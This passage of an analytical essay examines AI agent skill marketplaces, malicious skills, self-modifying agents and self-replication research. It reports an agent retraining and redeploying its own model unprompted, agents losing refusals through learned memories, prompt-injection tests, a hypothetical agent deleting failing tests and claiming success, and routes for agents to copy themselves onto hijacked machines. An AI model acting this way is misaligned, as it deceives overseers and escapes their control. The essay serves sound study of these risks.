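The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, and measured rates vary widely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills from two registries for suspicious patterns, ran the 4,287 suspicious skills in isolation and confirmed 157 as malicious. That rate, 0.16 percent, would give a 4.7 percent chance of at least one malicious skill among 30. The rate is probably an underestimate, because the search would have missed any malicious skill that matched no pattern. At the 12 percent rate Koi found on ClawHub, the chance would be about 98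 percent.

The risks are not really independent, either. A single attacker was responsible for 54 percent of the 157 malicious skills, so bad skills are likely to come in clusters. Fewer owners would then have a bad skill than the formula implies, but those who do may have several.

Security scanners give much higher rates, but these are hard to believe because the scanners disagree about which skills to flag. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three marketplaces: ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. Between 4 and 42 percent of skills failed the check, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Five scanners had all examined 27,111 of the skills from Skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

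The researchers then sampled 2,887 flagged cases and used a language model to compare each skill with the project around it. A skill that probes a network for weaknesses looks alarming on its own but makes sense in a project that builds security tools. Only 15 cases, or 0.52 percent, still looked suspicious. Scanners had already flagged every skill in the sample, so this figure does not estimate the share of all skills that are malicious. The sample left out ClawHub because skills there have no surrounding project to compare them with.

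The study shows that scanners raise a great many false alarms. It cannot show how many skills are malicious, because nobody has a reliable list to check against and a careful attacker could build a convincing project around a bad skill. The researchers also found a danger that scanning would miss. Marketplace entries for 121 skills pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects that a stranger could have taken over, so a harmless skill might have become malicious while its listing stayed the same.

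### Whether fixes spread as well

Even a part that isn't malicious can cause trouble. When a reader of Fowler's essay asked whether it wasn't good for developers to share advances, Fowler replied that a small change can abruptly alter how a complex system behaves, in this case the worldwide network of developers and their running agents. A small improvement might seem benign at first but have unpredictable consequences once it had spread across that network.

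Fowler gave no example involving agents, but Moltbook's skill comes close. The extra checklist step was a small change for any one owner, but across the whole site it gave whoever ran Moltbook's server the ability to change what a very large number of agents did. Testing a single agent would not have measured that effect.

Fixes and safety checks can also spread the same way. A developer who finds a good way to make agents ask before deleting files can publish it as a skill, and others can copy it. Registries can also act quickly on a warning. After Liu, Chen and colleagues reported the 157 malicious skills they had found, the maintainers removed them all.

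But deleting the original does not remove the copies. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), one malicious kit was still in 487 public repositories in late November 2026, 413 of them forks, although the account that first published it was gone. Edits often fail to reach copies too. Seddik found that only 20.9 percent of copied skills followed a later edit of their source, while earlier research on copied files of ordinary code found that 47 to 84 percent adopted security fixes.

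Fixes are therefore at a disadvantage, because a bad skill does damage wherever someone installs it, while a fix has to reach every copy. Separate copies do offer some protection, since a harmless copy stays harmless if somebody later tampers with the original. Seddik recommends that platforms distribute links to numbered versions instead of loose copies. Owners would then learn of a fix at once, but they would receive a malicious update just as fast unless they checked each new version before accepting it.

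Researchers can also trace copies that nobody recorded. Zhu and colleagues started from 938 skills with security-relevant code and found 6,376 related skills that might need inspection. Across the whole collection, 95 percent of matching pairs had different authors, so warning the original author would rarely be enough.

### Reviewed and unreviewed marketplaces

Most of these skills reach users through marketplaces, which differ in how much they check uploads. In early 2026, ClawHub let anyone upload skills without requiring a code review. By March it was scanning uploads with two systems.

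| Marketplace | Checks | Where the files are stored | Malicious skills found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub at the time of ClawHavoc | No code review | ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 in Koi's audit |
| skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | None | Mostly GitHub | 157 of 98,380 |
| ClawHub, after it added checks | VirusTotal and its own AI scanner | ClawHub | Some of the 262 in *MalSkills* |
| Skills.sh | Several outside scanners, but no sign-in for publishers | GitHub | Some of the 262 in *MalSkills* |
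| SkillsDirectory | Moderation and more than 50 automatic rules | GitHub | Some of the 262 in *MalSkills* |

Security reviews miss some malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven registries. Of these, 262 were previously unknown cases in the three registries that claim to check for security problems. ThreatRoundup describes a malicious skill on Skills.sh that had passed three security audits.

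The table cannot show how much review helps. The two registries without checks had a far lower rate than ClawHub in February, perhaps because attackers had targeted ClawHub specifically. The researchers also used different methods, and none compared the same uploads with and without review.

False alarms are one reason review is difficult. Cisco's scanner flagged 14 percent of the skills it examined on Skills.sh. If only 0.16 percent were malicious, as in the two registries without checks, the scanner would have raised nearly 90 alarms for each malicious skill, even if it caught all of them. People who see that many false alarms are likely to start ignoring alarms altogether.

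Reviewers can do better by choosing which repositories to check. In a test on past data, Seddik estimated that checking the 100 repositories that others were most likely to copy from would have prevented 14.9 percent of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5 percent for the 100 with the most stars. "High-risk" means that a skill can do dangerous things, such as run programs, but most such skills are probably harmless. Even a list drawn up with hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter of these adoptions, because roughly half involved skills that were new.

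Checks also cost money, and not every user gets them. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic scans Claude add-ons for malicious code only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats. Smaller companies can install the same add-ons but have to read the code themselves.

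## Agents that change themselves

An agent that can write files can also add and rewrite its own parts. The argument's third premise is that modular agents can do this easily. Agents have changed themselves at every level, from saved notes to model weights, but there is much less evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which such changes build on one another.

### What an agent can change

The possible changes run roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

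| What changes | Example | What the agent needs | How a person can check the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and instructions | An OpenClaw agent edits SOUL.md | Permission to write its own files | Read the text |
| Tools | An agent writes a script and keeps it for later | Somewhere to store and run code | Read and test the code |
| Scaffold code | An agent rewrites its own file editor | Access to its source code | Compare versions and run tests |
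| Model weights | An agent retrains the model it runs on | The weights and enough chips | Test the new model's behaviour |
| Design of a successor | An agent redesigns a network during training | Control of a training run | Test the finished model |

An agent can change its memory and instructions as easily as it writes an email, because both are plain text. Tools take a little more work. Fowler's example from 2023 was Voyager, a Minecraft agent that writes small scripts for itself to reuse. An agent that calls a closed model over the internet can change its memory, instructions, tools and scaffold code, but not the model's weights.

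Work on successors is more recent. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works inside another neural network's training run. It reads the network's internal state, diagnoses what the network is failing to learn, and changes the training data, objective, architecture or weight-update rule. This is self-modification only in a loose sense, since the agent and the network are different systems. Fowler avoided this problem by treating self-modification as a special case of making a new agent.

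### Whether saving a note counts

Self-modification has to be a lasting change to the agent itself, so saving a note counts if the scaffold loads the note into later prompts. For example, an agent might write in MEMORY.md that its owner dislikes early flights, and a week later book an afternoon flight that it would otherwise have passed over. One can check whether a file is part of the agent by deleting it and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. Deleting a report that the agent wrote for its owner, or a log that nothing reads, would not change the agent's behavior.

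Moltbook's skill is only partly a case of self-modification. An agent modified itself when it added a step to its checklist to fetch instructions from the site's server. But if the site's operator later changed those instructions, it would be the operator who changed the agent's behaviour.

On this definition, self-modification is very common and mostly trivial. Notes are included because a record of past events can work like an instruction, though a stricter definition might count only changes to how an agent works and not to what it knows. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested its safety every ten. The agent was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. With that episode in its memory, it began to treat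 refunds as the way to get high ratings.

### Fowler's argument about labelled parts

Fowler began with three reasons why people cannot redesign themselves. Living tissue is hard to manipulate precisely, compatible parts are scarce, and nobody has a detailed map of their own brain. Software hardly faces the first two obstacles, but Fowler argued that an AI consisting of a single neural network still faces the third. Such an AI could easily find ways to run faster, but before making any major change to itself it would have to work out how billions of numbers produce its behaviour. A language model agent can skip this step because its memory, prompts and tools are separate, labelled parts. For example, it can find the memory module and replace it without knowing how the model works.

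The same labels help people inspect an agent. Fowler said a clearly marked "goal" module would be easy to monitor, but only human restrictions would prevent the agent from rewriting it.

Fowler imagined an agent whose memory database is too small and which starts storing memories in a second database meant for logs. One reader replied that restrictions against this kind of change are easy to impose, since developers could deny the agent access to the logs, but that they only help if somebody imposes them. OpenClaw's developers instead let agents edit the files that hold their own instructions.

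Fowler was right that agents can edit labelled parts without deciphering a network, and several research systems now do so routinely. His claim about neural networks has held up less well, because an agent can change a network's weights by retraining it, which requires only examples of the desired behaviour and ordinary training software. The software calculates the changes, so neither the agent nor anyone else needs to understand the weights.

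A capable model can even edit its weights directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave four sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, access to their own weights and graded answers to practice maths problems. Each model could write code to change its weights and run itself up to 20 times to see the effect, but the researchers blocked every form of training. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, examined its own internal activity, changed the weights where it had measured a difference, and compared its answers before and after. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Fowler thought this kind of self-study would be an obstacle, but the session took a few hours on a single chip.

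The gain was narrow, however. The edit made it rarer for the model to repeat itself until it ran out of space, as the original sometimes did, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. The model withdrew its edit in five of its first eight sessions of this kind. The smaller models did worse. The one with 2 billion parameters never made an edit, and the one with 4 billion withdrew edits that had left it unable to solve anything. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. Labelled parts thus make self-modification easier, as Fowler said, and matter most for weaker models.

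### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system improves agents that write software. Changing such an agent is itself a software task, so an agent that gets better at writing software should also get better at changing itself. The system repeats five steps.

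1. It keeps an archive of agents. At the start, the archive holds a single agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.
2. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
3. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. This modified copy is the child.
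4. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks. A child that passes this stage gets 50 more, and on SWE-bench the most promising ones get a further 140.
5. The system adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. It discards the others.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real repair tasks from Python projects, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. The first agent solved 20.0 percent of the tasks, and the best solved 50.0 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the share solved rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

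The changes were ones a human programmer might make. The first agent could only view or overwrite whole files, while its descendants could view particular lines and replace a single passage. Descendants also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

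Zhang and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 tasks, on which the full system scored higher than on the whole test.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
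| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the first agent makes every change is the most informative about self-improvement. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, even though the agent making the changes never improved. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11 points. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary trial and error, but a substantial part came from agents getting better at changing agents. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the ten-point difference there.

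One run of the system on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and only about half of the child agents could still edit code. The agents could not change the archive, the rule for choosing parents, or the model.

### What later systems added

Similar systems appeared at about the same time. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reported a rise from 17 to 53 percent on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark version Zhang and colleagues used. Later work has loosened the Darwin Gödel Machine's limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a possible parent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools during a task. Hyperagents, from 2026, can edit the procedure that produces the changes. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this brought gains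 in more than one field.

Other researchers let the model change as well. The agent in *SIA-W* first improves its scaffold and then trains its model's weights on feedback from the task. On LawBench, where the task was to identify the right criminal charge, doing both scored 16 percentage points higher than changing the scaffold alone.

These results show that agents can improve themselves and keep the improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field conducted in September, reached a similar conclusion. It found that some systems had also become better at producing further improvements in limited settings, but none had shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

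### An agent that retrained its own model

Researchers designed all of these systems to improve themselves. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 study by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, examined whether an agent would do so without being told to. One instance of an open-weight model ran a coding agent, and another ran an application that the agent had to maintain. Both instances loaded their weights from the same files.

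The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language Irregular invented, and at first it got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or replacing the model. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, and tools for testing, training and deploying a new model.

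The agent identified the shared model as the source of the problem, retrained it and put the new version into service. This replaced both the model behind the application and the model that would run future instances of the agent.

Irregular then varied the conditions and found that agents proposed retraining more often when they had access to weights and training tools, and less often when there was an obvious fix in the application's ordinary code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or project files suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole process.

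Retraining can also change more than the fault it is meant to repair. In Irregular's tests, a retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another case, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Because every service and agent used the same weights, each change affected all of them at once.

The set-up made retraining attractive, because the model could not already know an invented language and the agent had everything it needed to train and install a replacement. We therefore cannot infer from the experiment how often agents would do this in ordinary companies. The result is also not evidence that the agent wanted to change itself, since the repair task alone explains its actions. But this makes the result more relevant to everyday use, because a routine request can lead to self-modification when one model serves several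 purposes. Irregular recommends that owners decide separately whether an agent may train a model and whether the trained model may be deployed.

### Agents that become less safe as they learn

An agent that improves on one measure can get worse on others that nobody is testing. Shao and colleagues looked for such losses in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps it follows).

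Models that trained on data they had generated became less safe in every case, even when the data contained nothing harmful. Memory had a similar effect. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software tasks three times and saved the strategies it found. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 percent before the tasks to 54.4 percent with those strategies in its prompt.

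A search program improved a coding agent's workflow by having the agent make three attempts and combine them into one answer. As a side effect that would have been hard to foresee, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The step that chose among the attempts favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was sometimes the most harmful one.

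Agents also misused tools they had made. In one test, an agent wrote a tool for unpacking archives and later had to unpack a file that an attacker might have rigged to overwrite the system's password list. Across eight models and 25 such pairs of tasks, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average.

Simple remedies only partly restored safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original level. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safety score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, also short of its original level.

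More recent models have the same weakness, with one exception. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models memories in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback. In the customer-service cases, ten of the models then behaved unsafely at least 90 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never behaved unsafely in these cases or in those about sales, medicine and finance. Its results suggest that the weakness depends on the model and is not inherent in having memory. The researchers chose the memories to be misleading, so the test measures how easily bad experience corrupts an agent, not how often agents have such experience.

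### OpenClaw agents that edited their own files on Moltbook

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which agents changed themselves and became slightly safer. Over 48 hours, OpenClaw agents read and posted on Moltbook while the researchers tracked what the agents changed. The agents used four open-weight models and began with one of three versions of the SOUL.md file. The least cautious version had instructions to trust others unconditionally, and the most cautious had instructions to put security first and verify everything.

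Agents kept what they learned in six forms, including new text files, logs, Python code and edits to SOUL.md and their skills. This makes their changes hard to monitor, since a person who watches only the memory file would miss changes stored anywhere else. How much they changed depended on the model. Agents with the weaker models read the forum without altering their own files. Those with MiniMax-M2.1 rewrote SOUL.md extensively, unless they had started with the most cautious version of it.

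The researchers then tested whether the edits made agents easier to attack. They built 30 web pages with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text for an agent to obey. They tested each model on the pages twice, first with an original SOUL.md and then with a version that a MiniMax agent had edited while on Moltbook.

| Model | Successful attacks with the original file | Successful attacks with the edited file |
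|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

Successful attacks fell from 35 to 24 in total, and no model became more vulnerable, but two of the four models improved by only one attack each. All four used the same edited file, so the experiment tested only one agent's changes. It also tested only resistance to prompt injection.

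Liu and colleagues think that the agents became more wary because of what they read. Of the 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety and 12 discussed attacks, an unusual emphasis that the researchers attribute to human interference. A forum full of posts praising unconditional trust might well have made the agents less wary. The results are therefore compatible with those of Shao and colleagues. The customer-service agent repeated whatever had earned high ratings, and the Moltbook agents absorbed advice about security. In both cases, the agent's safety depended on what it learned from, so an attacker who can influence that material can influence the agent.

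### When change becomes runaway improvement

None of these agents improved without limit. Whether self-modification can do so depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. Call the first gain *g* and suppose that every later gain is *r* times the previous one. After *n* rounds, the total is

*g* × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*),

as long as *r* is not exactly 1. If *r* is below 1, the total approaches *g* / (1 − *r*) and never passes it. With a first gain of 10 points and each next gain half as large, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which approaches 20. If each gain is 1.1 times the previous one, growth has no limit.

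| Each gain compared with the last | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 times as large | 65 | 100 |
| Equal | 100 | No limit, 10 points a round |
| 1.1 times as large | 159 | No limit, ever larger steps |

The points must be on an open-ended scale, because a test score cannot exceed 100 percent. The table also shows that improvement can be large without being runaway. With a ratio of 0.9, the gains shrink toward zero but add up to ten times the first gain.

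The pace of self-improvement depends on how long each gain takes to find as well as on its size. If each gain is 1.1 times the last but takes 1.25 times as long to find, the gain per month falls by 12 percent with every round. Growth still has no limit, but it keeps slowing down. For progress to accelerate, the gains have to grow faster than the time needed to find them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are consistent with a ratio above or below 1. Its improved agents made better changes than the first agent did, so gains fed into later gains. Such feedback alone doesn't make growth run away, since it occurs even at a ratio of 0.5. Qwen3.5's weight edits are even weaker evidence about the ratio, because every session started again from the original weights.

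### Why a fixed model may limit the gains

Gains are likely to shrink when an agent can change everything except its model, because the scaffold decides when to call the model and what to send it, but the model still has to produce the answers. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task in one half of a test and no chance on the other half. With one attempt per task, it solves 10 percent of the test. A scaffold that makes ten attempts and always recognises a correct answer raises this to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 45 percent, but more attempts can't raise it above 50 percent.

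Better scaffolds can do more than retry. A new tool, or a way to split a task into smaller steps, may let the model do tasks it never could before. In principle these improvements have no limit, since an agent can write any program, including one that trains a new model. But the model has to think of the improvements, write them and judge whether they work, and at some point it will probably run out of good ideas that it can carry out.

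Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and one of their tests shows how the model contributes to it. They took the best scaffold from the SWE-bench run and replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score rose to 59.5 percent, whereas the newer model had scored only 19.0 percent with the original scaffold. The better model could make better use of the improved scaffold. The gain on LawBench from training the weights as well also suggests that performance depends on the model as well as the scaffold.

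Whether an agent's owner could achieve runaway improvement depends partly on which parts of the agent they can change. Owners who rent a closed model can improve only the scaffold. Owners with downloaded weights can retrain the model, but few have the chips to do much more than adjust it. The companies that train leading models can change every part, including the design of the next model.

### Whether one project can pull away

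If self-improvement did take off somewhere, its effect on everyone else would depend on how quickly the gains spread. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson expected powerful AI to consist of more parts and pieces of knowledge than any one project could make. He therefore expected a project that traded and copied parts to outpace one that worked alone, so improvements would spread and no one would get far ahead.

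Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself would need much less from outsiders. Its gains would go straight into its next redesign, and parts made for other AIs might not fit it. He compared the process to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly less than one other to split, and grows by itself if the average is slightly more than one. The first project to cross that threshold could get far ahead of all the others before they had time to copy it.

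Scaffolds have developed much as Hanson expected. Developers copy skills by the million, and one protocol connects agents from rival companies to the same tools. Improvements that agents make to themselves can also help other models. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the SWE-bench score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. But the gain can be small. The system's run on the Polyglot benchmark used o3-mini for the tests, and the resulting scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 32.0 to 33.3 percent.

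Yudkowsky's case is stronger for work inside the companies that train models, which do not publish their best weights or most of their training methods. These companies now use their own models for research. *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* (Walsh, 2026) reports that AI wrote 80 percent of Claude's codebase. The effect on research speed also depends on how much of researchers' time goes to writing code. Suppose that share is 40 percent and AI does four fifths of the coding instantly. The same research would then take 68 percent as long, making it about 1.5 times as fast. Further gains would have to come from the rest of the work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for chips to run them.

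METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate is more direct evidence. But one doubling of speed doesn't show whether the feedback model's ratio is above 1. Runaway improvement would require the faster research to produce a further speed-up, and then another, each soon enough after the last.

Even a single doubling of speed could open a large gap if only the leader had it. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and then works at double speed for a year while its followers continue at the old speed. The leader makes 24 months' worth of progress and the followers make 12, so the lead grows to 15 months.

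Nothing like this has happened to the lag between public models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about half as far behind the leaders at its release in November 2026 as DeepSeek-R1 was in January 2025. Followers may have sped up too, by using AI in their own research or learning from the leaders' published models. The smaller lag favours Hanson, but only for public models. A laboratory that kept its best models for its own research could pull ahead for some time before the public lag showed it.

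## Agents that copy themselves and compete

When an agent improves itself, the improvement has more effect if other agents inherit it. The argument's fourth premise is that agents copy and vary, and that the kinds that spread best become most common, whether or not they serve anyone well. People already make millions of copies of agents' parts. Agents can also copy themselves, but so far they have mostly done so in tests.

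### The three conditions for selection

Selection occurs in any population where members differ, copies resemble their originals, and the differences cause some members to leave more copies than others. The members don't have to be alive or want to spread. A chain letter with a threat of bad luck for anyone who breaks the chain will outlast one without it, even though the threat is empty.

Agents easily meet the condition of variation. Two OpenClaw agents with identical files start to differ once each writes something about its owner. *Personality Self-Replicators* treats any such addition as a mutation and argues that agents can mutate freely and still function. This is truer of text than of code. Only about half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's child agents could still edit code, but a language model can usually make sense of an instruction file with a clumsy new paragraph in it. Agents can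 also split and combine, since one can take over part of another's files.

Inheritance is less reliable because an agent's files, even when copied exactly, only partly determine its behaviour. For example, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested four models with the same edited SOUL.md, and the success rate of attacks varied widely between them. If an agent copies its files to a new server and connects the copy to a cheaper model, the copy may behave quite differently.

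Copies can also inherit what earlier ones learned. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether small open-weight models could spread across cheap household devices. Part of the task was to set up a working model on a new device. The success rate for this part was 45 percent in the first generation and rose to as much as 84 percent when the models left notes for later copies, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

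Skills, at least, clearly differ in how often they are copied, since some spread widely while most adoptions lead to no further copies. But this difference counts as selection only if the skills themselves cause it. Because developers usually copy whole collections, a mediocre skill could spread just because it is in the same collection as a good one.

Agents and their parts therefore roughly meet all three conditions when people copy them. Whether they would meet them without people depends on whether agents can make copies that survive.

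### How a rare kind of agent takes over

Suppose there are 1,000 agents. Of these, 990 copy slowly and increase by 2 percent a day, and 10 copy fast and increase by 10 percent a day. After *t* days there are

990 × 1.02^*t* slow copiers and 10 × 1.10^*t* fast copiers.

| Day | Slow copiers | Fast copiers | Fast copiers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 30 | 1,793 | 174 | 9% |
| 60 | 3,248 | 3,045 | 48% |
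| 90 | 5,884 | 53,130 | 90% |

The fast copiers are in the majority by day 61, though after a month they might seem only a minor nuisance. They don't have to harm the slow copiers to become the majority. The slow copiers more than triple in number in the first 60 days, but their share of the population still falls by half.

Unreliable inheritance slows this greatly. Suppose only half of the fast copiers' offspring copy fast and the rest copy slowly. The fast copiers then increase by only 5 percent a day and make up about 5 percent of the population after 60 days. Their share never passes 37.5 percent, because they keep adding slow copiers to the population.

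The growth rates in this example are those after deletions. If the fast copiers increased by 10 percent a day but hosting companies deleted 8 percent of them each day, they would grow no faster than the slow copiers and would stay at 1 percent of the population. The example also assumes unlimited money and computing power. In a real population both would be limited, and the two kinds would compete for them.

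### When people choose what to copy

In Fowler's version of the premise, people copy the agents. The agents are then selected for "having humans fork your code", whatever qualities the programmers think they are choosing.

Developers can choose between agents only by what they see. Suppose two agents try to repair a program and both fail. One reports the failure, while the other deletes the failing test and reports that all tests now pass. A developer who spends ten minutes evaluating each agent will probably fork the second. If thousands of developers choose this way, agents that impress people will displace more useful ones.

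Fowler thought the most profitable agents might be dangerous for a related reason. If programmers favour whichever agent best carries out an instruction such as "make me as much money as possible", they select for agents that pursue a goal by any means that work. He also speculated that an agent aware of how people chose between agents would do better than one that merely followed instructions, especially if it could deceive the people choosing. An agent that could spread without relying on people would have the greatest advantage.

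There is some evidence that what developers copy differs from what they publicly admire. In Seddik's test, checking the most-starred repositories would have prevented far fewer adoptions of high-risk skills than checking the repositories developers were most likely to copy from. This fits Fowler's distinction between what people think they favour and what they spread. The result doesn't show that the copied skills were deceptive or worse.

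People can also correct their mistakes. A developer whose agent deletes tests will eventually release broken software and may then switch to a more honest agent. People are therefore likely to choose badly mainly where results are hard to check or the damage falls on someone else. Agents that copy themselves aren't subject to this correction. Being useful helps them spread only if it brings in money or persuades somebody to leave them running.

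### Copying an agent's files or copying its model

An agent can copy just the small files that define it and connect the copy to a model that somebody else runs. Or it can copy the model's weights too and run them on a machine it controls.

An agent can easily copy its own files. In an example from *Personality Self-Replicators*, Alice tells her OpenClaw agent, BobClaw, to make a copy of itself on a hosting service. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies SOUL.md and its other files across and starts the new agent. Both agents have the same personality and apparent goals. Alice asked for the copy and can delete it, so nothing has gone wrong. Copying becomes worrying when nobody is paying attention or when the agent runs somewhere that no person controls.

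Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, copying 50 KB of files takes less than a tenth of a second, while copying a large model with a terabyte of weights takes more than nine days. A data centre with a connection a thousand times as fast could send the weights in about 13 minutes. But companies guard the weights of closed models, and an agent would have to get past their security first.

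An agent that runs on open weights can copy itself without stealing them, because the copy can download the model from a public site. But the copy still needs hardware, and even a compressed Kimi K3 needs about 18 H100s, which an agent would struggle to obtain unnoticed. Small models need far less. Nolan reports that Anthropic was able to run a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, though slowly, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each.

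An agent that copies only its files is therefore easier to reproduce but depends more on other people. It needs someone to host its program, a company to run the model, and usually a way to pay both. A copy with its own weights doesn't need the model company, and if it runs on hijacked machines, it doesn't need a willing host or a way to pay either. But it loses some ability, because the models that fit on cheap hardware are much weaker than the best ones.

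*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that agents copying their files will become a problem sooner than models copying their weights, but will do less harm. A model that can steal its own weights from a well-defended company might also be able to do much worse things. The essay compares agents that copy their files to computer viruses, which make people lose money, time and trust but do not threaten civilisation. It adds that the threat will grow as the models behind these agents improve.

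### What tests of self-copying have found

The most systematic tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Its benchmark *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, divides self-copying into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining model weights, starting a copy on another machine, and keeping it running for a long time. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families. Models could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass financial services' identity checks and to set up copies that lasted.

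The best model in those first tests scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families. However, a model got credit for a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 6.7 percent chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. An agent that gets one try at opening an account would succeed far less often than the score suggests.

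The latest published results, in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, cover 11 of the 20 evaluations. On these, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60 percent. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at starting copies and keeping them running. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed at self-copying in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to copy itself unprompted.

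An agent that usually succeeds at each step of copying itself may still rarely complete the whole process. Suppose copying takes four steps. An agent with a 60 percent chance at each step completes all four 13 percent of the time (0.6^4), while one with a 90 percent chance does so 66 percent of the time. If an agent tries once a week for four weeks before somebody shuts it down, it leaves about 0.5 copies on average at the lower rate and 2.6 at the higher one. A population grows only if each agent leaves more than one copy on average, so a moderate improvement at each step can make a shrinking population grow.

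Models have improved a great deal since summer 2025, so the RepliBench scores probably understate what current models can do. More recent tests have looked at the whole process of self-replication. *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* (Landymore) describes a Palisade Research report in which models copied themselves onto other machines without human help. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 researchers built a prototype AI worm that learned as it spread from machine to machine.

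In Anthropic's tests, the small models handled many of the individual steps but could not combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They also expect the number of copies to double every few days, which would be slow for a computer worm.

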